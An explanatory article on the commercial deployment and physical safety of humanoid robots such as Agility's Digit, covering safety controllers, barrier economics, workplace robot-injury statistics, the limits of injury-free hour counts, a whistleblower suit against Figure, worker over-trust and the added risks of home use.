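At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, the logistics company GXO uses the humanoid robot Digit to lift plastic totes off wheeled mobile robots and place them on conveyors. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), GXO began with a pilot in late 2023. In June 2024 it signed a multi-year agreement to pay for the robots as a service.

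*Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the bearing maker Schaeffler uses one Digit humanoid at a plant in South Carolina to move machine parts into an industrial washer. Schaeffler has announced plans for hundreds of humanoids in its US and European plants by 2030. Toyota's Canadian car plants are also customers of Digit's maker.

Other projects are tests or plans. In 2023, Amazon began testing Digit on empty totes. The farm machinery maker AGCO plans a 2027 pilot in Kansas in which Digit will sort and stack parts and put totes into storage, according to *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026).

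Even Agility's deployments are hard to classify as production or trial. The company calls them commercial, while The Robot Report described Digit in June 2026 as "in commercial trials". Agility had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of about $140 million. That revenue is equivalent to renting out about 18 robots for a year at the $8,500 a month Agility plans to charge for its next model.

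Figures for other makers are thinner. The Chinese business site Huxiu collected several of them in *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026):

- Figure's humanoids ran for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory and moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or about 72 an hour.
- Robot Era's humanoids started at about 100 items an hour in a working logistics centre. After half a year of adjustment they reached 1,200, the pace of a skilled worker.
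- UBTech reports total working time on the order of ten thousand hours.

Huxiu found no operator that had published a project's price, working hours, human interventions and savings together. The hours and part counts don't show how close people came to the robots.

Tesla's Optimus is still a prototype, according to *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026). Boston Dynamics announced in January 2026 that the first production models of its humanoid, Atlas, would go to its owner Hyundai and to Google DeepMind. Hyundai planned to use Atlas in car production from 2028. Apptronik announced in 2024 that Mercedes-Benz and GXO would test its humanoid, Apollo.

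### What 65,000 hours amounts to

*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, September 2026) reported that Agility operates in nine customer facilities and has logged more than 65,000 hours, the largest total published by any maker in Huxiu's comparison.

Agility doesn't publish how many robots produced this total. It would take about 31 robots a year to reach it if each worked 40 hours a week, or about ten at the 120 hours a week that Agility uses in its financial model.

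Agility was also already using the figure in June, so it is older than the September reports suggest. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* attributed the hours to "deployment commitments" across nine facilities, which does not necessarily mean that robots were working at all of them.

The tote count is hard to reconcile with the hours. GXO reports more than 100,000 totes moved at the Georgia site. At a trade fair in 2025, Digit moved 66 totes an hour. At that pace, 100,000 totes would take about 1,500 hours. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) gives a different figure for GXO of more than 300,000 orders, but an order may not be the same unit as a tote.

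Other sites contributed hours too, and GXO's milestone may be out of date. Even so, the 65,000 hours probably include a lot of waiting or slower work. The robots also worked those hours behind barriers, so the total is limited evidence of how safely they work near people.

### How Digit's safeguards developed

Agility Robotics began as a small university research team that built robots for its own use and gave little attention to safety. The company says this changed once customers began using the robots.

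The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop, so protection depended on someone watching the robot. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. This created a new hazard, because Digit fell if it lost contact with the controller.

In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced that the next version had an onboard safety controller, an emergency stop button on the robot, a wireless pendant with another emergency stop, and a protocol for safety messages between components. The controller can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

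Digit also gained a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power. Digit stops the same way if communication fails, so a lost signal no longer has to cause a fall.

heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the new controller's safety functions meet performance level d. The grade covers functions such as ordering a stop. During the stop, the robot also needs its balancing software and leg motors, and Agility's announcement gives no failure rate for those, the same gap that Siemens found with the Unitree G1.

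None of these changes let Digit detect a person, so Agility kept every deployed robot behind barriers, including the one whose installation passed a laboratory's field evaluation in 2025. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, describes the barriers as about waist high and compares them to the lines factory workers already know not to cross.

A waist-high barrier keeps people away from the arms but doesn't fully contain a falling robot. If Digit, which is about 1.75 m tall, stood half a metre from a 1 m barrier and toppled like a rigid post, it would come to rest against the barrier with its head nearly 30 cm over the other side. The cell's layout therefore has to keep either the robot or people well back from the barrier.

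### What Digit 5 is meant to do

Agility unveiled Digit 5, the fifth generation of its Digit humanoid, on 15 September 2026. It is meant to be "cooperatively safe", the humanoid industry's phrase for a robot that can work near people without barriers. Agility calls this a designation, but it is not a certification grade and no outside body awards it.

Agility describes cooperative safety as people and robots sharing a space at a safe distance. Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, distinguished this from collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot may handle the same object at the same time, Tech Briefs reported. In the terms of ISO 10218, cooperative safety is closer to speed and separation monitoring than to power and force limiting.

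Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, describes three layers of protection:

- **Detection and response.** New sensors and Agility's own AI look for people, running on the safety computer from NVIDIA. When somebody is too close, the robot stops, moves out of the way or sits down.
- **Signals.** Digit 5 uses lights and sounds to warn people that it is about to move.
- **An independent safety controller.** This supervises the robot separately from the software that plans its work.

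In the McKinsey interview, Johnson describes a person and a humanoid approaching each other in an aisle. The robot first has to recognise that it is facing a person and not a stone pillar. It then powers off parts of itself so that it cannot endanger the person. A standing humanoid can power off its arms but not its legs.

Stopping and sitting both rely on the balance controller, at least until the robot is down. Moving away also requires free space and keeps the robot moving near a person, who may step the same way. Agility has not published the rules Digit 5 uses to choose among these three responses.

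Agility is also adding safety systems outside the robot. In *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, Koetsier reports a partnership with FORT Robotics, which supplies a handheld stop control and systems that give the robot information its own sensors can't collect. That information could help at blind corners, where onboard cameras can't see a person in time.

### Announcements and test results

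The launch announcements describe Digit 5's design, but they don't report how often it fails to detect people, how far it travels before stopping, how long it takes to sit down or how often it falls during these responses. Agility itself argues that standards should require developers to quantify how well safety AI performs, identify why it fails and monitor it after release. Such figures for Digit 5 would be more informative than the hours its predecessors logged.

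Digit 5 would also release more energy in a fall than the earlier model, which weighs about 65 kg. It weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its weight were spread evenly from head to foot, a fall would release about 1,150 joules, more than twice the figure for a humanoid of average size. A quarter of its weight resting on somebody's chest would exert about 320 N, against a limit of 140 N for lasting contact. Johnson told McKinsey that Agility had solved cooperative safety, but that claim needs stronger evidence for a heavier robot.

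The schedule has also slipped. In August 2026, Ticong reported that the first units would reach customers in December. Johnson had earlier aimed for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. After the launch, Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026) listed availability as the first half of 2027 for selected customers and the end of 2027 for everyone else.

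Agility plans to widen the release after gathering operational and safety data, so the first customers' sites will be part of the testing. A cautious customer would keep the barriers up during that period and record how often the detector misses someone on the other side of them.

Some news reports overstate how freely humanoids work around people. Rojas, for example, writes that Digit works without a safety cage, but Agility says every Digit in the field has had barriers. Only the new model fits Rojas's description, and no customer had received it when the article appeared.

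### Why barriers limit the business

Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". Assuming he meant feet, each enclosure would cover about 18.6 square metres, and 150 of them would take up about 2,800 square metres, not counting aisles.

The work lost because of the walls may matter more than the floor space they take up. The Schaeffler robot delivers parts faster than the washer can process them, so it spends part of its time waiting. Without walls, it could walk to another machine in the meantime, but inside them it can walk only a few metres.

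The waiting matters because Agility's financial model, as reported by Huxiu, is based on a Digit working 120 hours a week. In the model, the robot costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or about $400,000 over five years. Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, rising by 5% a year. The next table applies the same prices to shorter weeks, assuming that an hour of the robot's work replaces an hour of a person's.

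| Useful work per week | Labour replaced over five years | Cost of the robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | $1.05 million | $0.40 million | +$0.65 million |
| 80 hours | $0.70 million | $0.40 million | +$0.30 million |
| 40 hours | $0.35 million | $0.40 million | −$0.05 million |

The robot breaks even at about 46 hours of work a week. Digit 5's battery runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine, so the robot could be available for more than 20 hours a day. But it replaces labour only while it has work to do, and one station behind a wall may not provide enough.

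Agility claims that a buyer recovers the upfront cost in about 1.1 years. Huxiu points out that this counts only the robot. The same calculation gives about 1.4 years when installation and annual fees are included.

Agility has more than $300 million in multi-year orders for Digit 5, but they depend on the robot meeting contractual milestones and technical specifications. The announcements don't specify whether working without barriers is one of these requirements.

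Removing the walls wouldn't free all the space. In the Siemens cell, a person could cover about 2 m in the worst-case time the G1 needed to stop. If Digit 5 needed the same distance on every side, its protected zone would cover about 12.6 square metres, two-thirds of the area of a walled cell. The zone would move with the robot and matter only when somebody was near, but in a busy aisle the robot would stop often, which would again reduce its useful hours.

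Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, argues that humanoids will become important only if companies can reduce their cost and make them more dexterous. Even if a humanoid could go anywhere in a factory without barriers, it could do few jobs if it could only carry totes.

### Wheels, fences and legs

According to Bloomberg's report on Digit 5, humanoids with legs are less predictable than similar machines on wheels and a bigger safety risk near people. A wide wheeled base keeps the robot from falling when the power fails, if the base is large enough for the robot's load.

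By a rough calculation, a wheeled robot that weighs as much as Digit 5 and holds Digit's maximum load, 22.7 kg, would need a base extending about 30 cm in front of the robot's own centre of mass, plus a margin. A base that size would fit in most aisles. If the load's centre is 0.6 m in front of the robot's, the load moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 9 cm. If that combined centre is 1 m above the floor, braking at 2 m/s² has the same tipping effect as moving it forward by another 20 cm.

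Wheeled robots can still crush feet, and their arms have to meet the same contact limits. But their makers do not have to prove that a balance controller will work during every stop, and a standard for driverless trucks already exists.

Most of the jobs that humanoids have done so far do not need legs. At GXO, wheeled robots bring totes to the humanoid Digit, which works in a small area and moves them onto a conveyor. A conventional arm behind a fence could do this faster than any robot is allowed to move near people. At Schaeffler, the washing machine limits how fast the work can go, so a faster arm would not help, but a fixed arm might still be able to do the job.

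Agility replies that customers do not have to rebuild anything, because it designed Digit 5 to fit the shelves, aisles and workstations that people use. The robot can reach up to 2.2 m and change grippers between jobs. Jonathan Hurst, Agility's co-founder, told investors that the company had never set out to build a machine that looks like a person, and O'Brien notes that the earlier Digits had birdlike legs.

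Humanoids can fit into buildings made for people, which is an advantage over fixed arms, which need their own foundation and a layout planned around them. The advantage over wheeled robots is weaker, because most warehouse aisles are flat and carts already run along them. Legs are more useful where there are steps or thresholds, or where the floor is too cramped for a wide base. Agility's published factory work includes no examples of these conditions.

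## Does a factory record show that a robot is safe?

Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, believes that humanoids will reach people's homes by way of industry, Claims Journal reported. On that view, hours of factory work are evidence that a robot is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on what the robot did in those hours, who was near it and what the company counted. Ordinary industrial robots have decades of injury records, which can be used to check how much a factory record can establish.

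### How robots have killed workers

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

| Circumstance | Deaths (out of 41) |
|---|---|
| Stationary robot | 34 |
| Mobile robot | 7 |
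| Robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power | 32 |
| Account mentions maintenance | 24 |
| Account mentions a robot cell, cage or curtain | 10 |

In twelve of the seventeen accounts that specify the kind of maintenance, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

Layne also summarises investigations by NIOSH and its state partners. In one case, an injection moulding machine started its cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. In another, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Nobody had properly shut down and locked out the power in either case.

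German figures show the same pattern. According to Umbreit (2021), in *Industrierobotik*, more than three quarters of the accidents at industrial robot installations between 2010 and 2018 happened while somebody was clearing a fault.

With humanoids, the dangerous moments may come when the robot has dropped a tote, frozen or fallen, and a person steps over the barrier to fix the problem. Long stretches of undisturbed work give little evidence of how safe the robot is at those moments.

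The number of deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first half of Layne's period and 22 in the second. Worldwide, firms installed about 50,000 industrial robots a year at the start and 400,000 at the end, so the risk per robot probably fell. However, Layne did not calculate a rate. Most of the deaths also appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, so they are poor evidence about robots that work without fences.

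### Severe injuries

Employers in much of the United States must tell OSHA when a worker loses an eye, suffers an amputation or has to stay in hospital. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022.

Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* notes that pinching and pinning, which are both quasi-static contacts, were among the most frequent mechanisms with stationary robots.

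Sanders and colleagues conclude that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual hands and feet. A sensor that only locates a whole person, as radar tends to, would not protect against the most common severe injury. Foot injuries pose a separate problem because the official contact limits don't cover feet.

The reports cover only the 32 of 54 states and territories where federal OSHA has authority, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. The other 22 run their own schemes. They include Michigan, which tied with Ohio for the most robot deaths in Layne's study, and South Carolina. If the Digit at Schaeffler's plant in South Carolina injured someone, the accident would not appear in this data.

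Other countries count robot accidents differently. South Korea recorded 369 accidents in which robots injured operators between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

### Injuries in collaborative work

The largest set of robot injuries comes from Ohio's workers' compensation insurer. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) started with 2,399 claims that contained words such as "robot", "cobot" or "automat". Three reviewers read each claim and found that 1,076 involved a robot.

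About 85% of the claims were for minor injuries that needed medical treatment and no more than seven days off work, but six permanently disabled workers accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost. In 58% of cases, an object or piece of equipment struck, caught or otherwise touched the worker. Another 21% were strains, for example from lifting parts while loading a robot, and 11% were falls, slips and trips. Force limits and distance monitoring do little to prevent strains or falls, slips and trips.

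The reviewers classed 75.7% of the claims as involving "collaborative" work with a robot, but that doesn't show that cobots cause most robot injuries. They assigned the label from accounts of one to three sentences, and they counted applications such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative. Many of the claims date from years when cobots barely existed.

The data on cages are even less complete. In 55% of all claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot had a cage, and they identified only 336 robots as uncaged. Since 815 claims were labeled collaborative, at least 479 of those involved a robot that had a cage or might have had one. The Ohio data show that people get hurt while working closely with robots of all kinds, but not how dangerous a collaborative application under ISO 10218 is.

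Suresh and colleagues found that robot claims fell by 51% over the twenty years and suggest that better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they could not calculate injury rates because they had no reliable count of employees for all the firms. Claims could also have fallen because fewer insured workers were near robots.

Temporary workers in manufacturing made 98 of the claims, about 9%. Suresh and colleagues point out that such workers often don't know the workplace well and receive too little training. The first customers for humanoid robots are warehouses and factories, where temporary work is common.

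### Why the counts disagree

In 2017, NIOSH reported 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne, also at NIOSH, later found 41 for a period two years longer. The difference probably comes from what each search counted as a robot. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne could find only deaths whose written descriptions included one of the search terms, and considers 41 an undercount.

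Workers and employers also don't report every injury. Some workers don't file claims because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. Most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves, so the data leaves out some of the heaviest users of robots.

Better reporting would take little effort. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number, and NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* calls for a standard way to classify robot injuries. Investigators in Washington State still look for cases by searching injury reports for keywords.

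None of these counts includes the injuries that robots prevent by taking over heavy or repetitive work. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study in which exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. They also cite research from developing countries in which injuries rose in the first years after firms introduced robots and then declined. If humanoids follow the same pattern, injuries will be highest in the early years.

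### The rate for ordinary industrial robots

In Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety*, David Brandt, the cobot maker's technology officer, calculates an accident rate for Germany, which has both accident figures and an estimate of the number of robots. In 2020 there were 0.00043 accidents per industrial robot, or about one for every 2,300 robots. The figure counts accidents that kept someone off work for at least three days, and it had been falling by 6 to 7% a year.

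Brandt compares the German accident rate for industrial robots with a US estimate that a forklift has an 8% chance of an accident each year, which would make forklifts 186 times as dangerous. That ratio is doubtful because the figures come from different countries and may not count the same kind of accident. The German rate is still useful, but most industrial robots stand behind fences, so it measures the safety of robots and fences together.

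### What 65,000 hours can prove

Claims Journal's report gives Agility's hours but no count of injuries. Suppose that nobody was hurt at all.

If injuries happen at random, at an average rate of r per hour, the probability of having none in N hours is

P = e^(−r × N)

If a robot causes r injuries per hour on average, the probability of no injuries in N hours falls to 5% when r × N is about 3. A record of N hours without an injury therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/N. For 65,000 hours, that upper bound is about 4.6 injuries per 100,000 hours.

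The National Safety Council, a US non-profit, gives a 2021 rate of 2.7 recordable injuries (broadly, those that need more than first aid) per 100 workers. That is about 1.35 per 100,000 hours, assuming 100 full-time workers put in about 200,000 hours a year. The rate in manufacturing is usually somewhat higher than this average for all industries. Germany's 2024 rate was similar, although its definition is narrower. Safetyxperts' *Arbeitssicherheit Gesundheitsschutz aktuell* (2025) reports 20.61 accidents per 1,000 full-time posts, or about 1.3 per 100,000 hours if a post amounts to 1,600 hours a year.

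The upper bound on Digit's injury rate is 9.2 injuries per 100 workers, more than three times the current US average and slightly worse than the 8.9 that US workplaces recorded in 1992. The current average covers all workplace injuries, including falls from ladders and strained backs, so a robot that added injuries at the average rate would double the risk of an average job.

The next table shows how likely a clean record would be at each of four possible true rates, and how much clean operation would rule each rate out.

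| Assumed true rate | Per 100,000 hours | Chance of no injury in 65,000 hours | Clean hours needed to rule it out | Robots needed for 18 months at 4,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for 65,000 clean hours | 4.6 | 5% | 65,000 | 11 |
| US average for all work injuries, 2021 | 1.35 | 42% | 222,000 | 37 |
| One injury per million hours | 0.1 | 94% | 3 million | 500 |
| German industrial robots, 2020 | 0.011 | 99% | 28 million | 4,650 |

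The last row assumes that German robots also run 4,000 hours a year. Under that assumption, a robot nine times as dangerous as an ordinary industrial robot would still have a 94% chance of running for 65,000 hours without injuring anyone.

Records that cover fewer hours are even weaker evidence of safety. If Figure's humanoids injured no one in their 1,250 hours at BMW, that record would rule out only rates above 240 injuries per 100,000 hours.

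A single injury also raises the number of hours needed. With one injury in N hours, the upper bound on the injury rate becomes about 4.7/N, so showing a rate below one per million hours would take about 4.7 million hours.

Three million hours is a lot for humanoids today, but they could reach it. Agility has more than $300 million in orders, which would pay for about 750 robots at the five-year cost of $400,000 each in its financial model. If the orders went ahead, that fleet could log three million hours in a year. The evidence would come only after the robots had been working among people, which is a reason to widen their access in stages.

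### Failures that injure nobody

The rate of one per million hours is similar to the requirement for performance level d, but that requirement limits dangerous failures of a safety function, which do not always injure anyone.

A clean injury record is weak evidence that a robot's safety functions work. Suppose that one dangerous failure in a hundred leads to an injury. Three million hours without an injury would show, at 95% confidence, that injuries happen less than once per million hours. Dangerous failures could still happen up to once every 10,000 hours, a hundred times the maximum rate for PL d.

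The distinction also helps the manufacturer, because failures are more frequent than injuries and a company can test for them without hurting anyone. For example, it can trigger the protective stop every morning and record whether the robot halts in time.

### Hours that don't count in full

The calculation so far treats all 65,000 hours as equal, but every Digit in the field worked behind barriers, so for most of that time the robot could not have injured a passer-by. If a person was inside the barrier for 1% of the time, the record contains 650 hours of exposure. With no injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate is then one for every 217 hours that a person and a robot spend together. Nobody outside Agility knows the actual percentage.

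The robot also changes. In 2019, Umbreit advised German firms using collaborative robots to measure force and pressure again after every conversion, program change or software update, and to repeat the measurements periodically because wear can alter safety-related settings. Updates also limit the statistical evidence. If thirty robots each run 4,000 hours a year and get new software every three months, each version collects only 30,000 hours. Even with no injuries, that gives an upper bound of 10 injuries per 100,000 hours.

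Hours on an old version remain good evidence about motors, batteries and joints that have stayed the same, so it would be too strict to discard all earlier hours after each update. But Digit 5 differs from its predecessors in the ways that matter most near people. It weighs about twice as much, and it is the first Digit meant to detect people, so the 65,000 hours provide no evidence about that function.

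Companies also decide what to publish. They benefit from announcing hours and parts moved, and have no general duty to announce falls or near misses. A company could report its total at a favourable moment, or leave out a site where things went badly. An injury-free total from a company's press office is weaker evidence than the same total from an insurer, which has to pay when someone gets hurt.

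### What the record adds to design analysis

The calculation above ignores how the robot works and considers only whether it has hurt somebody. Engineers rarely have to rely on that alone. Siemens tested the button, the controller and the contactors of its emergency stop separately and calculated the rest from how they fit together, rather than running the system for 15,500 years to confirm its failure rate. For such a system, operating hours only need to confirm that the analysis has not missed anything.

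Operating experience is good at revealing hazards that nobody thought of during the risk assessment, such as the can of bear repellent in New Jersey. Accident records also showed the pattern of deaths during fault clearing, which has shaped the rules on locking out power and resetting safeguards.

For humanoids, the design analysis has gaps where the factory record is weakest. Neither the balancing software nor a neural network that recognises people has an established failure rate, so a company that can't calculate how often they fail has to measure it. Hours worked behind a barrier can show how often the robot falls over, if the company records its falls, but not how it behaves near people.

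### Data that would carry more weight

Events more common than injuries, such as falls, give more information per hour. If a fleet fell 65 times in 65,000 hours, the true rate would very probably be between 50 and 83 falls per 65,000 hours. An assessor could use that rate, for instance by combining it with how often somebody stands within falling distance.

| What the company would publish | What an assessor could learn from it |
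|---|---|
| Hours with a person in range | How much of the record involves any risk to people |
| Protective stops, with the distance left when the robot halted | Whether the robot stops in time and by what margin |
| Staged approaches, with the number of missed people | How often the detector fails, in which light and from which angle |
| Falls, with cause and direction | Whether balance is the main hazard, and how large a clear zone must be |
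| Near misses that workers report | Hazards that nobody had listed |
| Interventions by people | How often someone has to go in to the robot |

The 3/N rule applies here too, with the number of trials in place of hours. If a robot made 10,000 protective stops and all were in time, the chance of a late stop would be below 3 in 10,000. Thirty robots that each stopped twice a day could make that many stops in under six months. The trials would have to include difficult cases, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf while the robot is standing on one leg with a load.

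A robot's own log can't include people whom its sensors failed to detect, so a second system has to track them. Bajrami and colleagues, for example, installed cameras in two working cells to record where people went. Near-miss counts are also easy to misread, because a site with many reports may be dangerous or may have workers who trust management enough to report near misses.

Koetsier (2026) writes in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration shows nothing about rare and ambiguous situations. The article also presents a test proposed by Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI. Cass thinks a trustworthy company can show how each failure in the field leads to a change in the system, and estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the data systems this requires. iMerit sells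 services of this kind and stands to gain from the argument, which is sound but incomplete. A company can learn from its failures and still have many, so a buyer needs evidence both that it learns from them and that it has few.

### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure shows how much outsiders may not know about a company's tests. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He accuses Figure of dismissing several safety concerns and proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

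Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", and that Figure dismissed him in September, days after his most direct and best documented complaints (Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reprints the account). Kalil writes in *'Skull-Cracking Force'* that the lawsuit bases the claim about force on tests of the Figure 02 robot.

Gruendel also says that Figure had him prepare a safety roadmap for investors and "gutted" the safety plan in the month the funding round closed, Notebookcheck reports. He suggests that this could amount to fraud, and is asking for damages and a jury trial. The round valued Figure at $39 billion, according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025).

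Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that it will "thoroughly discredit" the allegations in court. No later ruling or settlement appears in press reports, so both sides' claims seem untested.

Many industrial arms could kill a person, and factories use them safely by keeping people away from them, so the claim about skull fractures is less damning than it sounds. The important question is whether Figure had an adequate plan for keeping that force away from people, and the two sides contradict each other on this. If there is a trial, it will mainly decide why Figure dismissed an employee, though it may also make test results public.

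Gruendel's account and Figure's record at BMW could both be accurate, because a robot can move 90,000 metal parts without touching anyone and still be able to fracture a skull.

### What makes workers trust a robot

A clean record may also lead people who work beside the robot to come closer to it and pay it less attention. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most deal with physical safety and fewer with matters such as trust and how safe people feel. The best experiments on trust used other kinds of robot.

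Arai, Kato and Fujita (2010) recorded the skin responses of people working near a moving robot arm in *Assessment of operator stress induced by robot collaboration in assembly*. The responses indicated more strain when the arm moved faster or came closer.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015), volunteers shared a task with a robot arm that either took its usual path or planned a path around where they were likely to be. When the arm planned around them, they finished about 6% faster, kept about 15% more distance from it, and said they felt safer and more comfortable. Whether people are unsettled when an arm leaves its usual path therefore seems to depend on whether it is moving out of their way. But the experiment was short, and people who repeat a task all day might come to prefer an arm that always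 does the same thing.

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, had a robot either behave correctly or make obvious mistakes, then ask volunteers to do unusual things. Volunteers rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but were about as likely to do what it asked. Workers may therefore be less careful around a robot they say they distrust than questionnaires alone would suggest.

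*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a more extreme case. A robot led volunteers to a room, navigating badly for half of them. The team then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including those who had just seen it navigate badly. They may have guessed that the fire was staged, and a frightened visitor in an unfamiliar building has little else to go on. A trained worker on a familiar factory floor has more reason to rely on their own judgement.

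Working conditions also affect the risk. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, reports survey data linking cobots with more intense work, less autonomy, more surveillance and more working alone. The cobots may not be the cause, since firms may introduce them where work is already intense. Working alone directly affects safety, because a worker pinned by a robot arm may have nobody nearby to press the emergency stop. Umbreit advises firms to teach staff what to do when a robot traps somebody.

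Over-trust is hard to correct through experience because people rarely see a reliable robot fail. Suppose a humanoid's detector misses one person in a thousand, and a worker walks past it ten times a day. On average, the robot would first miss that worker after about 100 working days, and by then the worker would have seen it respond correctly nearly a thousand times.

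## What changes when the robot enters a home?

Factory workers may grow careless around a reliable robot, but they are trained, and their employer is responsible for their safety. When a household buys a robot, nobody assesses the home for risks, and the people around it may include toddlers, frail grandparents and visitors who have never seen it before.

### Safeguards that a home lacks

The introduction to Part 1 of the industrial standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), limits it to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only "working adults". Most of the protections described so far depend on that condition.

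| In a factory | In a home |
|---|---|
| An integrator assesses the site and measures contact forces | The manufacturer assesses homes in general, and nobody inspects the actual one |
| The employer trains everyone who works near the robot | Owners may read the manual, but guests and small children will not |
| The floor is flat, dry and clear | Rugs, toys, cables, wet tiles, pets and stairs are in the way |
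| The robot does a few approved tasks | The owner can ask for a new task at any time |
| Fences or scanners keep people at a distance | The family lives in the robot's workspace |
| The employer has a legal duty to keep the workplace safe | A householder usually has no comparable duty |

In the United States, OSHA's policy is not to apply its rules to people who employ someone for ordinary household tasks in their own home. A cleaner whom a family hires directly would have less protection from the family's robot than a warehouse worker has from Digit. An agency that sends carers into homes still has an employer's duties.

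Keeping a distance is also hard in a home. The Unitree G1 in the Siemens cell needed about 2 m of separation. A robot that needed the same distance in the middle of a 3 m by 4 m kitchen would have to stop almost as soon as anyone came through the door. Some robots could work only in empty rooms, but if a robot hands people things or helps them stand up, its maker has to make contact harmless.

Detecting people is also harder in a home. Erikk Cass of iMerit, quoted by Koetsier, cites children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects as difficulties. A detector that reliably recognises upright adults in a warehouse may miss a baby crawling under a table or someone asleep under a blanket.

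Stairs make a fall much worse, because the robot drops farther and people may be standing below it. A 66 kg humanoid that tumbles down a flight 2.7 m high releases about 1,750 joules, more than three times as much as when it topples over on a level floor.

In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather lists untrained users among the gaps in current standards and argues that no uniform approach can cover every setting. The main concerns in a warehouse are stability and lifting, but in elder care they shift towards physical contact, emotional trust and ethics.

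### Why limits for adults do not protect everyone

The pressure limits in ISO 10218-2 come from the Mainz study of healthy adults aged 18 to 66. The limits don't cover children or frail people, who differ from those adults in more than having a lower pain threshold.

The force limit that applies depends on the height of the person the robot might hit. A two-year-old is about 86 cm tall, so the child's head is roughly level with an adult's hip. The official limit for a brief blow to an adult's thigh is 440 N, but there is no permitted value for a blow to the head. A home robot that swings a laundry basket at hip height could therefore hit a child's head instead of an adult's thigh.

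A push that doesn't hurt can still knock somebody over. The next table gives estimates of the steady push that tips a standing person backwards if they neither lean nor step. The body measurements are illustrative.

| Person | Weight | Height of the push | Centre of mass ahead of the heels | Push that tips them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 75 kg | 1.3 m | 12 cm | 68 N |
| Frail older person, leaning back | 50 kg | 1.2 m | 8 cm | 33 N |
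| Toddler | 12 kg | 0.6 m | 6 cm | 12 N |

All three figures are below the 140 N that a robot is allowed to exert on an adult's chest in lasting contact. A healthy adult would normally step back and stay upright, but toddlers and frail people often can't.

If a robot knocks over an older person, the fall may do more damage than the robot's contact. *Age-Related Reductions in the Strength of the Femur Tested in a Fall-Loading Configuration* (Courtney, Wachtel and colleagues, 1995) reports tests that loaded donors' thigh bones as a sideways fall would. Bones from donors with an average age of 74 broke at about 3,440 N, compared with about 7,200 N for donors with an average age of 33. A contact limit based only on bruising at the point of contact does not account for a hip broken in a fall.

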